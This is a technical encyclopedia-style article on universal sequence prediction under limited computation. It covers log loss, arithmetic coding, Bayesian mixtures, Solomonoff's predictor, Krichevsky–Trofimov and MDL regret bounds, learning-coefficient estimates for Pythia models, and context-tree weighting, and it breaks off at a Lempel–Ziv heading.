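# Universal prediction with limited computation

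## Predicting a sequence from an unknown source

Universal prediction, a topic in information theory and statistics, is the problem of forecasting a sequence of symbols generated by an unknown process. A forecaster who knew the process would use its probabilities. A universal predictor instead starts from a class of candidate processes and must predict nearly as well as the best candidate, whichever that is. The class can be small, such as all biased coins, or vast. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose class includes everything a computer program could generate. No computer can run that predictor, and much later work examines how much of its guarantee still holds when the predictor must run in reasonable time. The question has recently regained attention because, as the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction*, researchers trying to understand deep learning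 keep turning to Solomonoff's theory.

Symbols arrive one at a time, and in most of what follows they are 0s and 1s. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, based on the symbols so far. The data come from a *source*, which is a probability distribution over whole sequences. The predictor's *log loss* on each symbol, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for a probability of 1/4. It is zero if the predictor gave the symbol probability 1, and infinite if it gave the symbol probability 0. Developers of language models generally use the same loss under the name cross-entropy, as *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) notes.

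Let P(x) be the product of the probabilities that a predictor gave to the successive symbols of x. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the predictor's total log loss on x is −log P(x). Under log loss, predicting symbol by symbol is therefore the same problem as giving a probability to the entire sequence, as *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) explains. From here on, P(x) can mean either the product of the symbol probabilities or the probability given to the entire sequence.

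### Log loss as file size

Arithmetic coding turns any such predictor into a compressor, and the length of the compressed file in bits is about equal to the total log loss. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes the method as repeated zooming into the interval from 0 to 1. The encoder splits the current interval in proportion to the predictor's probabilities, with the lower part for 0 and the upper part for 1, keeps the part that matches the actual symbol, and repeats. Suppose a predictor gives 0 a probability of 1/2 at the start, and 3/4 after seeing 0 or 00. The encoder then processes the sequence 001 as follows.

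| Symbol | Its probability | Interval kept | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 to 3/8 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 9/32 to 3/8 | 2 |

The last interval has length 3/32, the product of the three probabilities, and the total loss of 3.415 bits is minus the logarithm of that length. The encoder needs a short binary string such that every binary fraction beginning with it lies inside the interval. No three-digit string works, but 0101 does, because every fraction that begins 0.0101 lies between 5/16 and 3/8. The codeword is therefore 0101, and its length of four bits is slightly more than the loss. A decoder that runs the same predictor can recover the symbols in order. The range lies below 1/2, so the first symbol was 0. It also lies below 3/8, so the second was 0, and above 9/32, so the third was 1. For the sequence 000, the loss is only 1.83 bits and the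 codeword is 00.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) prove in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that, for a decoder of this kind, rounding up to whole digits adds at most two bits. The encoder adds these bits only once per sequence, whatever its length.

A predictor's *regret* against another is its extra log loss on the same sequence, or equivalently the extra length of its file. A predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss has a log loss of 3 bits on any three symbols. The predictor in the table has a regret against it of 0.415 bits on 001 and −1.17 bits on 000.

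### Dominance

Write P for a predictor and Q for a source it has to compete with. P *dominates* Q if there is a constant c above zero such that P(x) ≥ c·Q(x) for every finite sequence x. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−log P(x) ≤ −log Q(x) + log(1/c).

Most of the theory rests on this bound, which does not depend on the length of the sequence. If c is 2^−100, P loses at most 100 bits more than Q, whether the sequence has ten symbols or ten billion. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.0001 bits per symbol. Conversely, if the regret against Q never exceeds b bits, then P(x) ≥ 2^−b·Q(x) for every x, so dominance and bounded regret are equivalent.

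The bound also assumes nothing about where x came from. If Q is a terrible model of the data, P may be terrible too, but its loss is at most 100 bits more than Q's. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses this point about Solomonoff's predictor, which is Bayesian in form but has a guarantee that holds for any data.

If Q really is the source, more follows. Averaged over sequences drawn from Q, the regret log(Q(x)/P(x)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Both Q(x) and P(x) are products with one factor per symbol, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per symbol. Taking the average of each term yields the *chain rule* for KL divergence, and together with dominance it gives

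E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ] ≤ log(1/c),

where d_t is the divergence between Q's and P's probabilities for symbol t, given the same past, and E denotes the average under Q. The errors of an endless run of predictions share one finite budget. With c at 2^−100, at most 1,000 steps can have an expected divergence of 0.1 bits or more, so nearly all late predictions must be nearly right. Goldberg and colleagues convert this into a statement about the probabilities themselves. For a budget of about s bits, the predicted distribution lies within ε of the true one at all but a fraction δ of the positions, once the sequence is longer than some constant times s/(ε²δ).

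The budget doesn't determine when the bad steps come. If a source tosses a fair coin a million times and prints only 1s afterwards, P can incur most of its loss in bits just after the switch. The divergence d_t tends to zero with probability 1 under Q, but the theorem that establishes this doesn't give a time by which d_t will be small. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) credits the theorem to Solomonoff's 1978 paper and to later work by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

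### Bayesian mixtures

The standard way to dominate a whole class is to average it. Give each source Qᵢ in the class a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let

P(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + …

This is a *Bayesian mixture*. No term in the sum is negative, so P(x) is at least wᵢQᵢ(x) for every i. This is dominance with c = wᵢ, so the regret against Qᵢ is at most log(1/wᵢ) bits on every sequence. The bound is just under 10 bits for a thousand equally weighted sources and just under 20 for a million. The class can also be infinite if the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, but some sources must then have very small weights and therefore large regret bounds.

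The mixture's prediction is a weighted average of the sources' predictions. After each symbol, the predictor multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source had assigned to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose a class contains only a fair coin and a source that always prints 1, each with weight 1/2. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* uses this pair to probe the limits of such bounds. If the data begin 111, the mixture gives the successive 1s probabilities of 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Its total loss is then 0.83 bits and will never reach 1 bit if the 1s continue. If the fourth symbol is a 0, which the mixture gave a probability of only 1/18, it loses another 4.17 bits. The total is now 5 bits against the fair coin's 4, a regret of exactly log 2. Late predictions can therefore be badly wrong, and the loss on the first 0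 grows with the length of the run of 1s before it. But a fair coin produces long runs so rarely that the expected divergences still add up to no more than 1 bit.

*Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) gives the mixture as the optimal predictor for average regret when the average over sources uses the same weights as the mixture. However, Sterkenburg cautions that a member of the class may converge on the right answers along some individual sequence while the mixture fails to, even though the mixture's regret stays bounded.

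Many tasks use a milder loss, such as counting errors. For any loss between 0 and 1 per step, Filan and colleagues cite Hutter's general bound that a predictor acting on the mixture's probabilities has an expected total loss of at most L + O(√L). Here L is the loss of a predictor that knows the source, and O(√L) is at most a constant times √L when L is large. They describe such bounds as tight. For the predictor in their own paper, they give the excess as at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D bounds the total expected divergence. If D is 100 and the source is so noisy that the informed predictor makes a million errors, their predictor is expected to make at most 20,200 more, about 2 percent. The limit falls to 200 on a deterministic source, where the informed predictor makes no errors.

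Predicting with a large class of sources adds little regret but can take far more computation. A mixture of a million sources adds only 20 bits of regret, but computing it directly takes a million times as long as computing the predictions of one source.

### Solomonoff's predictor

A universal computer can simulate every other computer when given the right program. Solomonoff's predictor M assigns to x the probability that the output of such a computer begins with x when its program is the results of fair coin tosses. Leike and Hutter (2015) define M this way in *On the Computability of AIXI* and note that it is equivalently a mixture over a very large class of sources. The coin tosses produce any particular program of K bits with probability 2^−K. If that program turns further coin tosses into samples from Q, then M(x) ≥ 2^−K·Q(x), so the regret against Q is at most K bits. *Hierarchical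 Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the constant in the same form. For a source with a program of 10,000 bits, the regret is at most 0.00001 bits per symbol over a billion symbols.

Solomonoff set out the idea in a two-part journal paper in 1964. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced the length of the shortest program for a string, now called Kolmogorov complexity, only as an aid to defining a universal probability. Sterkenburg reports that the paper contained several proposals, including a plain mixture over all computable sources, which Solomonoff noted was not computable. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the framework rigorous around 1970. Solomonoff published his convergence theorem in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems* (1978).

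No computable predictor can have this guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, there is a program that computes the predictor's probabilities at each step and prints a symbol to which the predictor gave at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, while the source that always produces this sequence loses nothing. The regret after n symbols is therefore at least n bits, so no constant bounds it.

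The contradiction does not arise for M, because M is not computable. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the probabilities of those whose output begins with x. The total never falls, but one cannot tell how much further it will rise, since a program that has printed nothing so far may still print something. The probability of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and an estimate of this ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both parts rise. Sterkenburg proves that M's predictions, unlike M itself, cannot be approximated even from below. One can stop the computation at any time and get a provisional prediction, but its accuracy is unknown. M also falls slightly short of being a probability distribution, because some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x).

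In 1997 Solomonoff proposed that M could still serve as an ideal, a "gold standard", against which to measure real predictors. Sterkenburg is unconvinced. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal computer and some limit on running time, and every computable approximation loses the universality that made M attractive. The choice of universal computer also matters, because switching computers changes K by at most the length of a simulation program, and that program can be arbitrarily long. These objections are strong against loose claims that a learning system "approximates Solomonoff", but much weaker against a computable predictor with a proven regret relative to a definite class.

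### Running time

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. At n = 1,000, n² is a million, while 2ⁿ has 302 digits. Even n^100 qualifies, but the definition is convenient because a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues apply this to a source by requiring a program that takes x and prints the probability Q(x) as a fraction, in time polynomial in the length of x. Such a source is called *evaluable*.

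Putnam's construction also applies to polynomial-time predictors. If a predictor runs in polynomial time, so does the program that defeats it, because that program only needs to run the predictor once per symbol. Hence no polynomial-time predictor dominates all evaluable sources. Dominance requires either a smaller class of sources or a predictor that runs longer than the sources, as happens when one mixes all programs under a time limit. The alternative is to use a weaker notion of success, for which the answers often depend on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

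Four questions therefore apply to every predictor from here on: which class of sources it covers, how much regret it incurs, how long it takes to run, and whether it belongs to the class it covers. A mixture of two biased coins, for example, is not itself a biased coin, but this does no harm because the mixture takes only slightly more computation than its members. Falling outside the class matters when a predictor needs far more computation than anything in it, because a neural network that fell short of such a predictor might still have learned all that its available computation allows.

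## Families with a fixed number of parameters

A mixture of a million sources can give each source a positive weight. A mixture of coins with unknown bias cannot, because the bias θ, the probability of a 1, can be any number from 0 to 1, and positive weights for that many sources would add up to infinity. The mixture instead spreads its weight over the interval as a density w(θ). A coin of bias θ gives probability θ^b(1−θ)^a to a string with a 0s and b 1s, so the mixture gives it

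P(x) = ∫ w(θ) θ^b (1−θ)^a dθ.

The best coin has zero weight by itself, but the coins close to it predict almost as well and have positive total weight. As the string gets longer, a coin must be closer to the best one to predict almost as well, so the total weight of such coins shrinks. The regret therefore grows with n, but only logarithmically.

### The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator

A uniform density leads to Laplace's rule, which predicts a 1 with probability (b+1)/(n+2) after n symbols. In 1981 Rafail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov studied the density 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))), which has more weight near 0 and 1. With this density, P(x) is 1/π times the integral of θ^(b−½)(1−θ)^(a−½). To get the prediction, start from the function θ^(b+½)(1−θ)^(a+½). It is zero at both ends of the interval, so its derivative integrates to zero, which gives

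(b+½) ∫ θ^(b−½)(1−θ)^(a+½) dθ = (a+½) ∫ θ^(b+½)(1−θ)^(a−½) dθ.

The integral on the left is π·P(x0) and the one on the right is π·P(x1). The probabilities of a 1 and a 0 are therefore in the ratio b+½ to a+½, so the predicted probability of a 1 is (b+½)/(n+1). This is the *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator*, which adds one half to each count and then divides by the new total. On the string 11011 it works as follows.

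| Symbol | 0s and 1s so far | Its probability | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 0 and 2 | 1/6 | 2.585 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 5/8 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 7/10 | 0.515 |

The product is 7/256, and the total loss is 5.19 bits. The best coin in hindsight has bias 4/5 and a loss of 3.61 bits, so the regret is 1.58 bits.

For an alphabet of A symbols, the rule adds one half to each count. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) bounds its regret against the best-fitting source by ((A−1)/2) log n + log A for every string of n symbols. For binary strings, this is ½ log n + 1, or just under 11 bits for a million coin tosses. The bound is nearly tight for constant strings. The rule gives a run of n 1s a probability of about 1/√(πn), while a coin that always lands on 1 gives it probability 1, so the regret is about ½ log n + 0.83.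 Laplace's rule gives the same run a probability of 1/(n+1), so its regret is log(n+1) bits, about twice as much.

The estimator also runs fast. It stores one count per symbol and does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each step.

### Half a logarithm per parameter

A cruder scheme, the *two-part code*, shows where the ½ log n comes from. The encoder looks at all the data, picks the best coin from a finite grid, sends that coin's number, and then sends the data encoded with that coin. In 10,000 tosses of a nearly fair coin, the fraction of 1s typically differs from the true bias by about 0.005, so digits of the bias much beyond that reflect chance. With 100 grid points, the coin's number takes 6.6 bits, which is ½ log n, and rounding to the grid adds at most about 0.7 bits to the encoded data. With 10,000 points, the number would take another 6.6 bits and save at most those 0.7 bits. With 10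 points, it would take only 3.3 bits, but rounding could add 72 bits to the data.

The best spacing is about 1/√n, because a shift of δ in the bias adds a number of bits proportional to nδ², which is constant when δ is 1/√n. The grid then has about √n points, so specifying one takes about log √n, or ½ log n, bits. A smooth family with k parameters needs such a grid for each parameter, for a total of about (k/2) log n bits. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen built a theory of statistical inference on codes of this kind, the *minimum description length* principle, in which one chooses the model that gives the shortest total description. *Joint fixed-rate universal lossy coding and identification of continuous-alphabet memoryless sources* credits him with the theorem that such a scheme achieves a redundancy of about (k/2) log n.

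Rissanen's *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation* (1984) proves that no predictor can do much better for families whose parameters can be estimated to within about 1/√n. For any predictor and any ε > 0, the average regret is at least (1−ε)(k/2) log n for almost every parameter value. Here "almost every" means that any exceptions occupy a volume of the parameter space that shrinks to zero as n grows.

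Some exceptions are unavoidable, since a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 has no regret against the fair coin. Solomonoff's predictor has a constant bound against every coin whose bias some program can compute to any desired accuracy. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so these biases have total length zero within the interval, and the constant bound is compatible with Rissanen's growing one. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) quotes a weaker lower bound by Krichevsky that predates Rissanen's. Under this bound, each predictor has a regret of this size on at least one source.

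### The constant term

The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator has a higher regret on some strings than on others. Yuri Shtarkov's *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages* (1987) gives a predictor whose regret is the same on every string of a fixed length n. It is built from the highest probability that any source in the class gives to each string. These maxima add up to some number S larger than 1, and dividing each of them by S gives the *normalized maximum likelihood* distribution. Its regret is log S on every string. No predictor has a lower worst-case regret, because raising the probability of one string means lowering that of another.

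For five coin tosses, S is 3.51 and Shtarkov's predictor has a regret of 1.81 bits on every string. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator has a regret of 1.58 bits on 11011 but 2.02 on 11111. Shtarkov's worst-case regret is therefore 0.21 bits lower, but his predictor has to know the length of the string in advance. After a first 1, it gives a second 1 a probability of 0.80 if the string will have two symbols and 0.79 if it will have five. Computing S also requires a sum over all strings of the given length. For coin tosses, this sum can be shortened by grouping strings with the same counts, because they have the same maximum probability, but most large models have no such shortcut.

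The number log S also measures how flexible a class is, since S is large when the class contains a good fit for many different strings. *Theory as data compression* (2026) applies this measure to behavioural economics, where it gives two models complexity penalties of 5.12 and 1.88. The common criteria AIC and BIC do not reflect this difference because they count parameters. In 99 percent of simulations, the model that gave the shortest description under these penalties was the one that had generated the data.

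For long sequences, a well-chosen mixture nearly matches Shtarkov's predictor. The choice depends on the *Fisher information* I(θ), which measures how fast the loss rises as one moves away from the true parameter. A shift of δ adds about ½I(θ)δ² nats per symbol to the loss, where a nat is 1.44 bits. For a coin, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and 101 for a bias of 0.01. Two coins with biases near 0.01 can therefore be distinguished at a fifth of the distance needed near 1/2, so a good grid is correspondingly finer there. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior density proportional to √I(θ), or to the square root of the determinant of I(θ) when there are several parameters. *Jeffreys' prior* gives roughly equal weight to every group of sources that one cannot distinguish using the data. For coins, it is the density that gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator.

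Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out the resulting constant in *Information-Theoretic Asymptotics of Bayes Methods* (1990). For a mixture with density w, the average regret against the true source is

(k/2) log(n/2πe) + ½ log det I(θ) + log(1/w(θ)),

plus a term that vanishes as n grows. With Jeffreys' prior, the two terms that contain θ add up to a constant, the logarithm of ∫√det I(θ) dθ. This integral is π for coins, which agrees with the expression ½ log(n/2πe) + log π in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) and comes to ½ log n − 0.40 bits. Uniform weights would do 0.65 bits better on a fair coin and 1.7 bits worse on a coin of bias 0.01.

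The constant is lower than the one in the worst-case bound partly because the predictor is compared with the true coin rather than the best-fitting coin, which always does at least as well on the data at hand. According to *An Integral Representation of the Logarithmic Function with Applications in Information Theory* (2019), the gap between the two coins, in nats, follows half a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. On average this is half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per parameter. The regret against the best-fitting coin is therefore about ½ log n + 0.33 bits for typical data from a coin that is not too biased. The regret on constant strings is still half a bit higher, because the formula does not hold at the ends of the interval.

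### A one-gigabyte file

A simple model of a file predicts each byte from the few bytes before it. Each combination of preceding bytes, called a *context*, has its own distribution over the 256 possible values of the next byte, which takes 255 free parameters. For a file of 10⁹ bytes, log n is 29.9, and the formula gives the following values.

| Preceding bytes used | Parameters | (k/2) log n |
|---|---|---|
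| 0 | 255 | 0.5 kB |
| 1 | 65,280 | 122 kB |
| 2 | 16.7 million | 31 MB |
| 3 | 4.28 billion | 8.0 GB |

The second-order model would need to shorten the file by more than 31 MB, about 3 percent, to make up for its parameters. The third-order figure cannot be right. A predictor that gives every byte a probability of 1/256 has a loss of exactly one gigabyte on this file, so no sensible predictor needs to have a regret of eight gigabytes.

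The formula assumes that k is fixed and that n is large enough to estimate every parameter accurately. The third-order model has 16.8 million contexts, so each occurs 60 times on average, which is far too few to estimate 255 probabilities. The formula's figure is already too high for the second-order model. A separate Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator in each of that model's 65,536 contexts has its own bound, with the number of times the context occurs in place of n. The sum of these bounds is largest when all contexts are equally common, at about 15,000 occurrences each, and even then it is only 14.6 MB. The constant term that the formula omits is no longer small, because it grows with k. *Minimax redundancy for Markov chains with large state space* (2018) proves a lower bound for models of this type in which n is divided by roughly the number of parameters before the logarithm is taken.

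Long contexts work even better on real files, because most combinations of three bytes never occur in them, and a context that never occurs adds nothing to the code length. Mixtures over tree models exploit this.

### Neural networks and the learning coefficient

For a neural network, the formula gives 15 bits per weight at n = 10⁹, or 1.9 GB for a billion weights. But there is too little data here for the formula to apply, and it also assumes that every change in the parameters changes the predictions, which is false for networks. For example, if a unit's output has weight zero, its input weights have no effect. Statisticians call such a model *singular*. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces k/2 with a number λ, the *learning coefficient*, which measures how much of the parameter space gives almost perfect predictions.

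Let K be the expected excess loss per symbol at a given parameter setting, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings with K ≤ ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ, possibly multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). In a regular model, K rises quadratically from its minimum in all k directions. The settings with K ≤ ε then form an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2) and λ = k/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a simple singular example with two parameters, K = (u+v)². Because K depends only on the sum of u and v, the settings with K ≤ ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½ instead of 1. A direction in which K rises only as the fourth power contributes ¼ to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect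 K contributes nothing.

The link to regret is the same as for coins. Settings with K below about 1/n lose only a constant amount over n symbols and together have a weight of about n^(−λ) in the mixture, so the regret is about λ log n. Watanabe's theorem adds a small correction, −(m−1) log log n, where m − 1 is the power of the logarithm in the volume. The theorem assumes independent samples and a loss that is an analytic function of the parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that λ is below k/2 whenever the settings that predict best form a curve or surface instead of a single point.

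In a regular family, λ is k/2 for every source. In a network, different solutions can have different values of λ, and the amount of data affects which of them gets the most weight in the mixture. Suppose one solution has λ = 50, and another has λ = 100 but its loss is 0.001 bits per symbol lower. The simpler solution gives the shorter total description up to about a million symbols, and the more accurate one does after that.

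The same coefficient appears in a bound for Solomonoff's predictor M. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) constructs a single program that draws a parameter setting from the prior at ever finer resolution while it generates data. The program's output probabilities stay within a factor of e^(π²/6), or 2.4 bits, of the exact mixture's. For a computable model with independent samples, dominance then implies that the loss of M exceeds that of the best setting by at most λ log n plus a constant. If a program can compute the best setting, ordinary dominance gives a bound without the logarithm, though its constant may be enormous for a network with billions of weights.

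Two practical difficulties make this theory hard to use as a benchmark. First, nobody can compute the mixture over all settings of a large network, and training produces a single setting by gradient descent. Whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety*. Second, the coefficient is hard to calculate. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks and reports that an earlier method misses known values by a wide margin in some cases.

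### Measurements on language models

For large networks, λ therefore has to be estimated. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) first proves that a two-part code can achieve λ log n by assigning short codewords to distributions that occupy a large volume of the parameter space. It then tests whether models with a larger estimated λ are harder to compress. The estimator starts from the trained weights and takes random steps, biased towards low loss and towards the starting point. It averages the loss along the way, subtracts the starting loss, and multiplies the difference by a fixed factor. If the loss around the trained weights is a quadratic bowl, each direction that the data constrain should contribute about ½ to the estimate.

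Urdshals and colleagues ran the test on Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints saved throughout training. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The number of values in this set grew almost linearly with the estimated λ, with R² values of at least 0.98. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but looser relation, which flattened out late in training for the largest model.

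This support is weaker than it looks from the R² values. The linear fits cover only selected ranges of checkpoints. Both quantities tend to rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. The fits also differ slightly from the paper's theory, which predicts that the *logarithm* of the number of values, rather than the number itself, should be linear in λ.

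A bigger problem is that the estimates are too small. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the unrealistic features of the method. If λ were 500, a network's parameters would add less than 2 kB to the code length at n = 10⁹, which is less than a page of text. Their formula for rounding, (λ/k) log(1/ε) bits per weight at a tolerance of ε, gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model, whereas rounding each weight separately takes at least one bit. The estimates may rank checkpoints of one model correctly, but they cannot serve as values of λ in a regret bound.

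Ji and colleagues found a likely reason in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. With standard settings, the random steps move each weight by several times its typical size and change the model's predictions, so they do not explore the neighbourhood of the trained solution. If the pull toward that solution is strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects little except the pull. The team instead computed the curvature of the loss on a bracket-matching task for each of the model's 144 components, and counted the directions in which the loss curves more steeply than a threshold. If λ were a fixed number at this scale, the count should level off as the threshold falls. Instead, each tenfold reduction of the threshold multiplied the count by about four at first, and by 6.7 and then 8.4 at the lowest thresholds.

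These figures come from a single model and a synthetic task, and Ji and colleagues varied one component at a time, but the results still bear on the form of the regret bound. For a quadratic loss and a bell-shaped prior, the mixture's regret rises with log n at a rate equal to half the number of constrained directions, and the threshold for counting them falls in proportion to 1/n. If the number of constrained directions keeps rising as the threshold falls, the regret grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n over that range.

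## Context trees and Lempel–Ziv coding

A model that always uses the same number of preceding symbols has to estimate separate probabilities for contexts that behave alike. A *tree source* uses a long context only where it makes a difference. It is a binary tree in which each leaf holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. The path from the root to the right leaf branches on the last bit, then on the bit before it, and so on. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) gives an example with three leaves. If the last bit was 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1, whatever came earlier. After 10 the probability is 0.3, and after 00 it is 0.5. A model that always used two preceding bits would need a fourth parameter, because it would treat 01 and 11 as different contexts.

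If the tree is known but the bit probabilities at its leaves are not, a predictor can run a separate Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator at each leaf, using only the bits that followed that leaf's context. If the tree is also unknown, *context-tree weighting* takes a weighted average over all trees up to a chosen depth D.

### Stop here or split further

Let E(s) be the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives to the bits that followed context s. Let 0s and 1s be the two contexts that extend s one bit further into the past. The method gives each context a second probability W(s), which equals E(s) at the maximum depth and otherwise is

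W(s) = ½ E(s) + ½ W(0s)·W(1s).

The first term covers the trees that stop at s, where one coin accounts for all the bits that followed s. The second term covers the trees that split further. The second term is a product because the bits that followed the contexts 0s and 1s have separate predictors. At the root, where the context is empty, W is the probability of the entire string.

With D = 1 there are only two trees, one with a single coin and one with a coin for each value of the last bit. The values below are for the string 010101 with a 1 just before it.

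| Context | Bits that followed it | E | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 000 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Root | 010101 | 5/1024 | 105/2048 |

The root's W is the average of 5/1024 and (5/16)². The mixture's loss is 4.29 bits, compared with 7.68 for the single coin and 3.36 for the pair of coins. Since each tree has weight ½, the regret against the better tree is at most 1 bit.

If the next bit is a 0, E for context 1 becomes 35/128, because the last bit was a 1, and context 0 keeps its value. The root's E becomes 5/2048 and its W becomes 45/1024. Dividing the new W by the old one, 105/2048, gives a probability of 6/7 for a 0. The pair of coins alone would give 7/8 and the single coin 1/2, so after six bits the better tree has 20/21 of the weight.

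### Why a huge mixture is cheap

A tree of depth at most D is either a single leaf or a pair of subtrees of depth at most D−1. The number of trees for each D is therefore the square of the number for D−1, plus one. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) lists the first six values as 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330.

At depth 5, a direct calculation would need a separate product for each of the 458,330 trees. The recursion needs only the values of E and W at the 63 contexts in these trees. Veness and colleagues attribute the saving to the distributive law. A tree that splits at the root has one of 677 subtrees on each side, which makes 458,329 combinations. The sum of their products equals the sum over the left subtrees times the sum over the right subtrees, so one multiplication replaces 458,329. The same step applies to the sum on each side.

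A new bit changes only the contexts that match the current past, which are the empty context, the last bit, the last two bits and so on. A tree of depth D therefore needs D+1 updates per bit. Willems and colleagues calculate that the running time is proportional to n(D+1) and that memory grows no faster. They count each arithmetic operation as one step, although exact probabilities need more digits as the string grows. *The context-tree weighting method* (Willems, 1998) removes the limit on depth and stores at most 2n−1 records.

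Predicting with a single tree source also requires following the past down to a leaf, which takes up to D steps. The mixture of 458,330 sources is not a tree source of depth 5, but it needs only a small multiple of the computation used by its most computationally demanding members. It is also the best possible predictor, on average, for sources drawn from its prior, so it is a fair benchmark for a transformer trained on tree sources.

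### The cost of the tree and the cost of its parameters

The halves in the recursion determine each tree's weight. Specifying a tree takes one yes-or-no decision at each node, split or stop, except at the maximum depth, where there is nothing to decide. A tree with Γ decisions has weight 2^−Γ. The three-leaf example has two splits and three stops, so when D is at least 3 its weight is 1/32 and it costs 5 bits. For a tree with L leaves and at least L symbols of data, Willems and colleagues prove that

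regret ≤ Γ + L(½ log(n/L) + 1).

The two terms are the extra bits needed for the tree and for its parameters. The tree term, Γ, is at most 2L−1 and does not depend on n. With three leaves and a million bits of data, the tree adds 5 bits and the parameters add at most 30.5. The parameter term grows as (L/2) log n, the lowest rate that Rissanen's theorem allows, and the bound holds for every string, not only on average. The bound is often loose on short strings. Willems and colleagues work through seven bits, 0110100, that their example source might generate. The mixture's loss on them is 8.43 bits and the true source's is 7.39, so the regret is about 1 bit, compared with a bound of 9.8.

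A large maximum depth D does little harm, because the bound for a tree includes terms only for the leaves it has. With D = 10, the bound against the three-leaf source is still 35.5 bits. A predictor that always uses all 1,024 contexts of length ten has a parameter bound of 6,109 bits on the same data.

The weights also favour small trees. Willems and colleagues show that other weights in the recursion can make all trees of a given maximum depth equally likely, with no loss of speed. At depth 8 there are about 2^150 trees, so describing any one of them would take about 150 bits, even the single leaf, which takes 1 bit under the usual weights.

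The predictor also doesn't have to decide when it has seen enough data to trust a larger tree. In *Waiting and Weighting*, Willems uses a simulation to track how much several trees contribute to the mixture. The true tree contributes most in the long run, but not always at first, and the mixture's loss follows that of whichever tree is contributing most at the time.

*Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) derives a similar bound for larger alphabets. With bytes, each leaf has 255 parameters instead of one, so a split needs much more data before it shortens the code.

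Trees can also be too rigid when the data change over time. If a million 1s follow a million fair coin tosses, a mixture of a fair coin and a source that always prints 1 loses 1 bit on each of those 1s, because the first 0 ruled out the second source. Veness and colleagues describe a predictor that instead mixes over *sequences* of models. Two models give 2ⁿ sequences, but the predictor needs only two running weights, because the chance of switching depends on the time and not on the earlier models. Its regret against a sequence with m switches among N models is at most (m+1)(log N + log n). For the coin tosses followed by 1s, the bound is 44 bits, compared with a loss of a million bits for the simple mixture. Context Tree Switching uses this method at every node in place of fixed weights of one half. Its running time is of the same order, and it compresses a standard set of test files better.

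### Lempel–Ziv parsing

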